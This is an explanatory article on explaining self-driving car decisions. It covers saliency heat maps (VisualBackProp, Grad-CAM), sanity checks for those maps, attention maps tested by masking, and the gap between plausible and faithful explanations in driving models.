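# Explaining what a self-driving car saw: heat maps, attention and relational scene graphs over long driving sequences

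## Driving models, driving scenes and two kinds of explanation

Research on explainable autonomous driving tries to give people reasons for what a self-driving car did, usually in a single event such as a turn or a stop. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian who has been walking towards the road for eight seconds, and somebody asks why. One answer is a heat map of the last camera image before the car braked, with the pedestrian in red and most of the street in blue. Researchers call this a saliency map, and it scores each part of the image by how much that part influenced a model's output. Another answer describes movement. The pedestrian was far ahead of the car and to the right, then walked towards the lane while the car approached. The distance between them became short, and the car braked.

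A researcher needs the driving model and one image to make the heat map, whereas the description requires no model, only the positions of the objects around the ego vehicle (the self-driving car whose behaviour is in question) over the whole eight seconds. At an ordinary walking pace the pedestrian covers about eleven metres in that time, and the last image shows only where the walk ended. That is the intuition behind the claim that image-based explanations fail on sequences longer than about four seconds. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a Qualitative Explainable Graph (QXG), which stores the relations between objects frame by frame.

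### Modular and end-to-end systems

How hard it is to explain why a self-driving car braked depends on the car's design. The older design is a chain of modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception finds objects and lanes in the data, prediction estimates what other road users will do next, planning produces a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Real systems split the work more finely. Stanley, which won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, ran around thirty modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020).

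Each module passes a readable result to the next. After an unnecessary stop, an engineer can trace these results back and may find that the perception module misclassified a shadow as a person. Errors also pass from one module to the next. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly to a collision.

An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one neural network that turns sensor input into steering or a planned path. ALVINN, an early example from 1989, took in a 30-by-32 camera image and an 8-by-32 laser range image, passed them through a hidden layer of 29 units, and output how sharply to turn. Tampuu and colleagues describe imitation as the dominant way to train such models. Engineers record human drivers, then adjust the network until its commands match the humans' on the same input.

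The argument for doing this is that the modular design discards information. Its perception module typically reduces each moving object to a box with a position and a size, and later modules cannot recover the rest. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network that works from the raw image can learn to use the reflections, which are missing from the list of object positions that a modular planner receives. Their other example is a ball that rolls into the road. On a residential street the car should slow down because a child may follow the ball, but on a motorway sharp braking may be more dangerous than hitting it. The designers of a modular system have to think of balls in advance, add them to the list of detectable objects, and set a penalty for hitting one in each context.

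An end-to-end network has few or no intermediate results to inspect. Training it to imitate human drivers makes this a bigger problem, because recordings of human driving are full of coincidences. For instance, a network could learn to brake whenever the car in front brakes. It would then stop correctly for most pedestrians without using any information about them. Its commands would look fine on ordinary roads, so nobody could tell from the braking alone that an explanation naming the pedestrian was wrong.

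Current systems mix the two designs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end architecture, but argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo. Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that can be trained end to end and also explicitly outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. But in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

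Explicit outputs, such as detected objects, are of limited help in explaining a driving model's planned path. EMMA, a research model from Waymo, produces both detected objects and a planned path from camera data. A correct box around a pedestrian shows that the network detected the pedestrian, but not that the detection affected the path, because the network may produce both in parallel without using the box to plan the path.

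The newest type, the driving vision-language-action model (driving VLA), takes in camera images and outputs text about the scene as well as a path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, presents these models partly as a response to the opacity of networks that map images directly to actions. Some do everything in one model, while others use a language model for slow deliberation and a separate planner for fast, safety-critical driving. In both designs the text reads like an explanation of the driving, but it may not actually explain it.

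### Frames, boxes and tracks

Describing the pedestrian's eight seconds requires a few perception steps that a heat map of one image does not. Belmecheri and colleagues define a scene as a sequence of frames, S = ⟨f₁, …, fₙ⟩, where a frame is the sensor data for one moment. Detection finds the objects in a frame and puts a bounding box around each, which is the smallest box, or nearly the smallest, that contains it. Tracking links detections of the same object across frames. The result is a set of objects O = {o₁, …, oₘ}, each of which appears in at least one frame.

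Describing a pedestrian's walk towards the road requires tracking, which links detections of the same pedestrian across frames. If the pedestrian passes behind a parked van and the tracker assigns a new identity on the other side, one eight-second approach becomes two shorter ones, and any description of how the pedestrian and the car moved relative to each other is also split in two.

Much of the research on such scenes uses *nuScenes*, a public dataset that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded in Boston and Singapore. They drove two small electric cars, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, and picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand. Annotators labelled two frames per second, which gives 40 per scene and about 40,000 in total. The cameras recorded twelve images per second, so roughly one image in six has labels. The pedestrian's eight seconds would span about sixteen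 labelled frames.

In each labelled frame, annotators drew a three-dimensional box around every object that belonged to one of 23 classes and had been hit by at least one lidar or radar point. They recorded each object's position, width, length, height and heading, along with attributes such as whether a person was sitting or standing. An average labelled frame contains 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles. Under the benchmark's rules, a program detecting objects at time t may use only the last half second of sensor data, while a tracking program may use all the data since the scene began.

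Two features of nuScenes affect the results researchers get from it. Caesar and colleagues chose interesting scenes, with busy intersections, construction sites and jaywalkers, so the dataset is not a sample of ordinary driving. Human experts drew the boxes, which went through several rounds of checking, so an explanation method that starts from them has cleaner data than a car's own detectors and trackers produce on the road.

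### Three questions in one

"Why did the car brake?" can be a question about what influenced the model, what was happening in the scene, or what the person asking needs to know. These questions can have different answers. An explanation may correctly describe a pedestrian walking towards the road even though the model's output depended on the brake lights of the car in front. A passenger may only want to hear that the car has detected someone.

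The literature often merges these questions, partly because data is lacking. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, separate introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify its behaviour after the fact. They wanted introspective explanations, but to get example sentences for training, they had people watch dashcam videos of human drivers, imagine being a driving instructor, and write down what the driver did and why. The resulting dataset covers more than 77 hours of driving, and every sentence in it is an observer's account. Kim and colleagues say that no ground truth exists for the controller's reasons, and they measure success by how well the generated text matches the human rationalizations. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, warn that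 most driving datasets contain video of the surroundings but nothing about the vehicle's internal state, so methods designed on them may not describe the vehicle very well.

Belmecheri and colleagues say that their graph explains the scene. They call its explanations post hoc rationalizations because they are made from an outsider's point of view, without internal knowledge of the actor. A post hoc explanation is produced after the fact by a method outside the model. The approach would therefore work equally well on a human driver or another car in the scene, but it cannot by itself reveal that the self-driving car braked for a bad reason.

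*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) collected human explanations of short driving clips and had other people judge them. The judges found explanations in terms of purpose more satisfying than explanations written in response to a counterfactual prompt, which discouraged talk of goals. Whether the driver was a human or a machine made no difference to the perceived quality. So a passenger may well prefer "it wanted to let the pedestrian cross" to a heat map, but that preference doesn't show whether the explanation is true of the model.

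### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for this gap come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In the braking example, a heat map that highlights the pedestrian in red is plausible to almost everyone, but it is faithful only if the pedestrian's pixels caused the braking.

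Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. They also argue that explanations can help users perform better without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

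Researchers still have to test the explanation against the model. For a heat map, they can erase the parts with the highest scores and check that the output changes, or erase those with the lowest scores and check that it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this kind of test assumes the parts of the input contribute independently of each other. That assumption is hard to maintain in driving, because whether a pedestrian is a reason to brake depends on the pedestrian's path and the car's path together, and a separate score for each patch of the image cannot represent that combination. They also think no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, and they would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is. How to do so is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis,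 notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models.

Recent experiments suggest that the plausibility of a model's explanations is a poor guide to its behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines image models trained with guidance on what their explanations should look like. One controlled setting had a built-in shortcut, a misleading cue that a model could exploit. Models with more plausible explanations did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, and models that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible explanations.

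There is less evidence from driving, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo, a driving VLA, before and after a round of training that rewarded accurate paths. The paths often improved even where an annotator found that the accompanying text had stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the model's real reasons for acting. In their example, a fallen tree blocks the lane. If the tree is the model's real reason for changing lanes, the car should go straight on once somebody edits the tree out of the image.

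### Who asks

Omeiza and colleagues sort the people who need explanations into three classes: end users and the public, including passengers and pedestrians; developers and technicians; and regulators, system auditors, accident investigators and insurers. Passengers mostly need short explanations that require no background knowledge. These explanations are partly meant to keep passengers' trust in line with what the car can do, since too much trust is as much of a problem as too little.

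For developers looking for faults, an unfaithful explanation is worse than none because it sends them to the wrong part of the system. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) reports a test of whether explanations help people find faults. Participants studied a model that judged whether a car could turn right, without knowing that obstacles on both sides of the road influenced its answer. None of the 20 people without explanations found the flaw, but 65% of another 20 did after seeing how an image would have to change for the model to change its answer. The second group also correctly predicted the model's answers to new images 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the first group. The groups were small, but asking people to find a real flaw is a harder test of an explanation than asking whether they find it satisfying.

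Investigators and regulators examine an event afterwards, often with only what the car recorded. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this situation with the "Molly problem", a case described by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving car with nobody inside hits her, and there are no witnesses. An investigator would want to know where Molly was in the seconds before the collision, whether the car detected her, and which rules and signs it acted on. A heat map of the last frame might help show whether the car detected her, but the investigator needs a record that goes further back to find out where she had been.

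## PilotNet and Grad-CAM: heat maps of the pixels that matter

NVIDIA's PilotNet is an end-to-end driving model that steers a car using one front-facing camera. Its engineers trained it on video frames paired with a human driver's steering, without labelling lane markings or kerbs, so they did not know which parts of the road it used. To find out, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, made heat maps of the camera images and tested whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering. Their method uses only the activity inside the network, whereas Grad-CAM, a more widely used method from the same period, works backwards from one output.

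### PilotNet's heat map, layer by layer

PilotNet has nine layers. The first normalises the image. The next five are convolutional layers. Each slides small filters over the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of responses from one filter is a feature map, and each response is an activation. Three fully connected layers then combine the activations into one number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn the car should make.

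Early feature maps are detailed, but they contain a lot that is irrelevant to steering. Later ones are coarser and more selective. The heat-map method, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) describe at greater length in *VisualBackProp*, combines the two:

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one.
2. Scale up the averaged map from the last convolutional layer to the size of the averaged map in the layer below.
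3. Multiply the two maps cell by cell.
4. Scale up the product to the size of the next layer down, multiply again, and repeat until the result is as large as the camera image.
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

Because the maps are multiplied, a spot stays bright only if activations are high there in every layer. The edge of a roof may produce a strong response in the first layer, but if the last convolutional layer barely responds to it, the product is close to zero and the roof disappears from the heat map. A lane marking that activates all five layers remains, with the sharp outline of the early maps.

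The method is also fast. It took 2.0 milliseconds per image on a laptop graphics chip, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that passes the output back through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. NVIDIA could therefore display the heat map on a monitor in its test car.

PilotNet's heat maps looked sensible. They highlighted lane lines and the bases of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. They also highlighted parked cars on a street without markings and the grass at the edge of another road. The earlier work used two other steering networks. When the left lane marking disappeared between two consecutive frames, one network's highlight moved to the right marking. On a sharp bend, the other network's steering was wrong by more than 20 degrees, and its heat map highlighted only poor cues.

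Sensible-looking highlights can still be hard to interpret. *Deep Steering* (2017) applied the method to another steering network and found that it highlighted lane markings, nearby vehicles and the silhouette of a valley. The heat map would look the same whether the silhouette helps to predict where the road bends or is a coincidence of the roads in the training data.

### Shifting the highlighted pixels

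To test the highlights, Bojarski and colleagues split each image into two sets of pixels. One set contained every pixel above a threshold in the heat map, plus a 30-pixel margin, and the other contained the rest. They slid one set sideways, left the other in place, and fed the altered image to PilotNet. They then calculated the median change in steering over 200 images.

Shifting the highlighted pixels changed the steering linearly, by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

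This is good evidence because it measures the effect on steering rather than how convincing the picture looks, but it has weaknesses. The team chose the 30-pixel margin by trial, and a wide margin makes it easier for the highlighted set to include whatever matters. They also did not compare their mask with another, such as one marking every strong edge on the road surface. If shifting those edges had changed the steering just as much, the result would be weak support for this particular method. Shifting pixels also creates breaks in the image that would not appear on a real road, a problem that later researchers have tried to reduce by removing objects photorealistically.

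*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers, which turn the features into a command. The mathematical analysis in *VisualBackProp* likewise covers a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer, not to the steering. It defines that contribution as a sum over every path from the pixel to that layer, where each path's share includes the weights of its connections. The heat map keeps the activations along each path but drops the weights, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues consider a good approximation when the filters are small.

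If a network computed both steering and braking from the same convolutional layers, VisualBackProp would produce a single heat map for both, so nobody could use the map to distinguish why the car braked from why it turned.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each output. It extends an earlier technique, the class activation map, which works for image classifiers of one particular design. Such a classifier averages each of its last feature maps to a single number, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds the results to get the score for a class such as "dog". Weighting and adding the maps before averaging gives the same score, and the summed map shows how much each position contributed to it.

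Most networks have further layers before the output, as PilotNet does, and so have no such weights to borrow. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients instead. A gradient measures how much an output y would change if one activation rose slightly. For a feature map Aₖ with Z cells, the weight is the average gradient over the map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

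L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a network has two feature maps, [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 3], [1, 0]], with weights 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted maps are [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]] and [[0, −0.6], [−0.2, 0]], which add up to [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.2, 1]]. Setting the negative values to zero leaves [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. The bottom right corner is hottest, the top left is half as hot, and the other two corners are cold. The last step is to stretch this grid over the camera image.

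Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for the classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so a distant pedestrian may fill less than one cell. Averaging the gradients can also hide a feature map's influence. If the gradients are +1 across the left half of a feature map and −1 across the right half, they average to zero and the feature map drops out of the heat map, even though the output depends on every part of it.

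### From a steering value to a single box

Selvaraju and colleagues note that y can be any differentiable output, so it can be a steering value. If positive values of y mean right, the heat map shows only what pushed the steering to the right, because the last step deletes whatever pushed it to the left. Reversing the sign of y shows the deleted part. In the example above, the weights become −0.5 and 0.2, and the map becomes [[0, 0.6], [0.2, 0]], which has no hot cells in common with the first. If a car swerves right around an obstacle, and a cyclist on the right makes the swerve smaller, the map for "right" could leave out the cyclist completely.

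An object detector outputs many boxes, each with coordinates and scores. To explain why it labelled one box "pedestrian", one can use that box's class score as y. Explaining the box's coordinates is harder, because there are four of them and Grad-CAM needs one number.

Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods*, tried the length and slope of the box's diagonal. They worked mainly with Faster R-CNN, a common detector, and KITTI, a driving dataset. KITTI is hard for heat maps because its objects are small and numerous. An average image has about seven objects, each covering about 9,100 pixels. In Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, the average is fewer than three objects per image, at 36,000 pixels each.

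They scored the maps with the Pointing Game, which counts a hit when the hottest pixel lies inside the box. Grad-CAM scored between 0.38 and 0.44 with the diagonal and between 0.10 and 0.22 with the slope, so its hottest pixel fell outside the box more than half the time in both cases.

Two other methods did much better. Guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels and discards negative values at each step, scored 0.76. D-RISE, introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), scored 0.75. It hides random parts of the image, reruns the detector each time, and gives the most heat to the parts that must be visible for the box to stay the same. Nogueira and colleagues preferred D-RISE because guided backpropagation produced scattered dots that were hard to read. But D-RISE has to run the detector many times for each map. *Real-Time Incremental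 Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) describes a faster method that applies linear transformations to saliency maps. On four driving video datasets, its maps were comparable in quality to the best existing ones and about a hundred times faster to compute.

The study by Nogueira and colleagues has two limits. First, the diagonal's length and slope stay the same when a box slides sideways, so the Grad-CAM maps explain the box's size and shape but not its position, which matters more for braking. Second, *DExT* (2022) and *ODSmoothGrad* (2023) had already extended gradient methods to box coordinates.

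The other limit is that the Pointing Game measures whether the heat is on the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A detector may use the road under a car to judge where the car ends, and a faithful map would then count as a miss. A method can also score well by design. *G-CAME* (2023), a version of Grad-CAM for detectors, ends by masking the map around the target, which keeps the heat near the object even if the detector used pixels elsewhere.

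In 2020, Tampuu and colleagues found no notable use of gradient-based maps in end-to-end driving, but such maps are now common there. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) uses saliency maps to check a steering model that was first trained on mirrored images to adapt it to Australian highways. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) has more than twenty figures of Grad-CAM maps for nuScenes driving scenes, some of them made from the end-to-end planner VAD-Base.

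*PRIMEDrive-CoT* (2025) presents Grad-CAM heat maps that highlight pedestrians and leading vehicles, and draws the strong conclusion that these visual cues validate the reasoning behind the model's decisions. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) is more sceptical, citing a finding that Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges the driving policy never used.

### Scrambling the network

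In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) present the best-known evidence against judging heat maps by eye. They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map, and they tested this in two ways.

In the first test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

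Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens Grad-CAM's map by multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map. The maps from these two failing methods stayed almost the same however many layers the team scrambled. On one of the similarity measures, though, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as theirs did.

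Integrated gradients, another popular method, adds up gradients while the image fades in from black and multiplies the total by the image. The outline of a bird was still visible in its map after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled almost at once.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained model. To explain the resemblance, they analyse a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby neurons are active. Across a uniform surface such as a wall, the same neurons are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active neurons changes, so the edge appears in the map whatever the weights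 are. A driving scene is full of edges that matter to a human driver, including kerbs, lane lines and the outlines of cars, so an edge detector's output could easily pass for an explanation of the steering.

The study did not test VisualBackProp, but part of the study's result applies to it because of its design. Scrambling PilotNet's three fully connected layers would make its steering meaningless but leave the heat map unchanged. The shifting experiment is therefore very important for PilotNet, because it is the only evidence that involves those layers.

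Several researchers replied that a method can fail these tests for reasons other than ignoring the model. In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which pass when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced the surviving outlines to multiplying by the image, which carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the weights.

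Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. If a picture contains one handwritten digit on a black background, even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, and a correct map of that network would highlight it. So they made pictures of two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Because the two maps differed, the method passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, not that guided backpropagation is reliable.

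Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) went further in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, arguing that a faithful map should stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of empty road, nothing in the upper layers can depend on that patch, so it should be cold in the map both before and after the scrambling. They also proved that random noise gets nearly the best possible score on the randomisation test, because two noise maps have nothing in common. When they covered the highest-scoring parts of images with blurred copies and measured the effect on the network's answer, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

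These replies weaken the test as a way of ranking methods. The original warning still holds, because a map that stays the same when the model's output changes completely cannot help anyone debug the model. Researchers still use the test, some of them more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections and uses the test only as a complementary check. One of the methods it examines, SplitLRP, produced almost identical maps after the last three layers had lost their weights, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

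Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the follow-up most relevant to driving, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They scrambled the weights of three detectors and scored by eye how much the maps changed, for both class labels and box coordinates. The scores depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on the older SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 but guided backpropagation scored 1, because its maps showed a checkerboard pattern that remained after the weights were scrambled.

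The scores come from only 15 detections, but they cast doubt on the best result in the KITTI comparison, the 0.76 for guided backpropagation, which was also applied to Faster R-CNN there. Guided backpropagation put the hottest pixel in the right place more often than any other method, but its maps for this type of detector may depend very little on what the detector has learned.

### Where, but not what

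Even if the red patch on a heat map correctly marks the pedestrian pixels that made the car brake, an engineer can't tell from the map what about the pedestrian mattered. It could have been the distance to the car, the direction the pedestrian was facing, or the presence of a person near a crossing. These possibilities lead to different predictions. If only the presence of a person near a crossing mattered, the car will also brake for someone there who is walking away from the road.

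Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Grad-CAM can locate the cat in a photograph, but its coarse map doesn't make clear why the network answered "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. They addressed this with Guided Grad-CAM, which brings out details such as stripes and pointed ears. But Guided Grad-CAM is one of the two methods that failed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, so the added detail may come from the image rather than from the network's reasons.

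The problem is worse in driving because several things usually matter at once. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) argues that saliency maps highlight only the most prominent one, and that researchers still lack ways to separate the concepts behind a driving decision.

In the PilotNet experiment, moving the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering in proportion to the shift, which showed that their position mattered. That evidence came from moving the pixels, and the heat map only showed which ones to move. PilotNet also takes in one image at a time, so the speed of other road users cannot directly influence its steering. Many newer models take in several frames, so a red patch on a pedestrian could equally reflect a response to the pedestrian's position or speed.

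## Kim and Canny's steering model: attention maps tested by masking

PilotNet's heat map is calculated separately, on a finished network, and does not affect the steering. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, instead built a network that has to compute a heat map in order to steer. Its attention mechanism gives each region of the camera image a weight and multiplies the region's features by that weight before the rest of the network uses them. Kim and Canny then blacked out the highly weighted regions one at a time and found that more than half had no noticeable effect on the steering.

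### From camera image to steering

The model shrinks each frame to 80 by 160 pixels and passes it through five convolutional layers of PilotNet's design. The result is a grid of 10 by 20 cells, each holding 64 numbers that describe the image around it. A recurrent network carries a summary h of the earlier frames forward from one frame to the next. For each cell i, a small layer f combines the cell's features xᵢ with that summary to produce a score, and a function called softmax turns the 200 scores into attention weights:

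αᵢ = exp(f(xᵢ, h)) / Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ, h))

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. Four cells with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 would have exponentials of about 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 1, and weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. With 200 cells and equal scores, every weight would be 0.005.

The model multiplies each cell's 64 numbers by the cell's weight, and the recurrent network uses the results to predict 1/r, the same steering value that PilotNet predicts. Earlier attention models added the weighted cells together, which discards each cell's position in the image. Kim and Canny kept all 200 cells side by side and found that this made the steering significantly more accurate.

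But this choice makes the weights harder to interpret. The next layer has separate connection strengths for every cell, so an attention weight of 0.01 followed by a connection of strength 50 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 followed by a connection of strength 1. A cell with a low attention weight on the map may still affect the steering a great deal.

Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving in California, or more than 1.2 million frames, from Comma.ai, Udacity and a Hyundai research centre. Most of it was highway driving in clear daylight. They left out frames where the car moved slower than one metre per second, and the model does not control the brakes, so its maps can explain a turn but not a stop. The training clips were 20 frames long, which is one second of driving in the two larger datasets.

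Kim and Canny compared the model with two others that had the same convolutional layers but no attention. The table gives the average steering error on test footage, in degrees. The penalty is a training term that pushes the model to spread its attention over more of the image during a clip.

| Model | Comma.ai | Hyundai | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet's design, no attention | 2.54 | 1.27 | 4.12 |
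| Recurrent, no attention | 2.58 | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| Attention, no penalty | 2.52 | 1.18 | 4.15 |
| Attention, penalty 10 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 4.17 |
| Attention, penalty 20 | 2.44 | 1.20 | 4.19 |

Attention made little difference to accuracy. Most of the gaps are around a tenth of a degree or less, while the errors have standard deviations of between 1.6 and 5 degrees. Kim and Canny see this as good news because engineers can have the maps without making the steering worse.

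### The causal filter

The maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, but also less obvious things, such as trees and bushes in the part of the image where road signs usually appear. Kim and Canny expected this. They compare attention to human peripheral vision, which registers that something is there before the eye turns to identify it. The attention mechanism has to pass on every region that might matter, and the rest of the network then uses some of them and ignores others. To find out which ones it used, they added a causal filter:

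1. Enlarge the grid of weights eightfold, to the size of the image, and blur it.
2. Scatter 500 points over the map at random, more densely where the weights are high. Treat time as a third dimension, so that points from neighbouring frames can belong together.
3. Group the points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins closely packed points into clusters and discards isolated ones.
4. In each frame, draw the smallest convex polygon around each cluster.
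5. Set all the pixels inside one polygon to zero, run the model again and measure how much worse its prediction becomes.
6. Delete the cluster from the map if the prediction is no worse.

On the Comma.ai footage, 62% of the clusters were spurious in this sense, as were 58% on the Hyundai footage. Kim and Canny give no percentage for Udacity, the largest of the three datasets. They also do not state how small a change had to be to count as no change, and the percentages depend on that threshold. Even so, most of the regions highlighted by this model's raw attention maps had no detectable effect.

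### What a black patch can show

With the filter, Kim and Canny tested each region separately, so they could tell a lane marking that affected the steering from a bush that didn't. This is an important advantage over the PilotNet test, in which Bojarski and colleagues shifted all the highlighted pixels at once and so showed only that the highlighted set mattered as a whole.

But the steering may change because of the black patch itself rather than the loss of what it covers. A sharp-edged black polygon in the middle of a road is unlike anything in the training footage, and the network may respond to it as it would to an object. Blacking out patches of the same size in parts of the image with low attention weights could test for this. Kim and Canny report no such control, so some of the clusters they kept may also be spurious.

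A region may still have mattered even if masking it doesn't change the steering. Suppose a lane has a clear marking on each side and either is enough to steer by. Blacking out one marking changes nothing because the other remains, so the filter deletes both, and the car appears to be following neither. The recurrent network creates a similar problem because it may still hold information from earlier frames about an object that the patch covers in the current one.

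Measuring how much *worse* the prediction becomes can also hide faults. Suppose a shadow pulls the steering away from what the human driver did. Blacking it out makes the prediction better, so a filter that works exactly as Kim and Canny describe would remove the shadow from the map, even though an engineer looking for faults would want to see it.

Their introduction describes a slightly different procedure, in which they set the attention weights to zero instead of the pixels. The two are not equivalent, because the pixels beneath a cell with zero weight can still affect the steering through neighbouring cells. With PilotNet's filter sizes and strides, each cell's features depend on a patch of the image 61 pixels across, in an image only 80 pixels high.

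Both procedures begin with the regions the map highlights. The filter can remove false highlights, but it cannot find a region that affects steering despite a low attention weight.

### Attention and written reasons

A map with a few red clusters is hard for a passenger to use, so in 2018 Kim and colleagues added a second network that writes a sentence about what the car is doing and why. They trained it on the observers' reasons described earlier, from the BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation) dataset. The dataset has 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds and more than 26,000 actions, each with a description ("the car slows down") and a reason ("because it is about to merge with the busy highway"). The driving network, or controller, now predicted acceleration as well as changes of course.

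Kim and colleagues implemented the distinction between introspective explanations and rationalisations through the way they connected the two networks. With strong alignment, the sentence writer receives features already weighted by the controller's attention. With weak alignment, it computes its own attention map, and training penalises it for differing from the controller's. They call both introspective. For rationalisations, they removed the penalty, so the sentence writer could base its explanations on any part of the video.

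In one clip, the controller's attention was on the car in front. The introspective explanations were that the car was slowing because the car in front was moving slowly or had stopped, whereas the rationalisation was that it was turning right. Across the test set, the introspective sentences were also closer to the human-written ones. On CIDEr-D, a score that rewards shared wording, the rationalisations got 62.0, strong alignment up to 66.1 and weak alignment up to 69.5. Human judges saw less of a difference. They rated the reasons correct in 66.0% of 250 clips for weak alignment, 64.0% for rationalisations and 62.4% for strong alignment, which puts weak alignment five clips ahead of rationalisation.

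Both measures are about plausibility. An introspective sentence could be faithful to the controller's attention and still mention something that had no influence on the driving. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that regions in an unfiltered map may have no causal effect, but they leave the causal filter to future work. They also write that regions outside the attended area cannot affect the output, though strictly that would require weights of zero there, which a softmax never produces.

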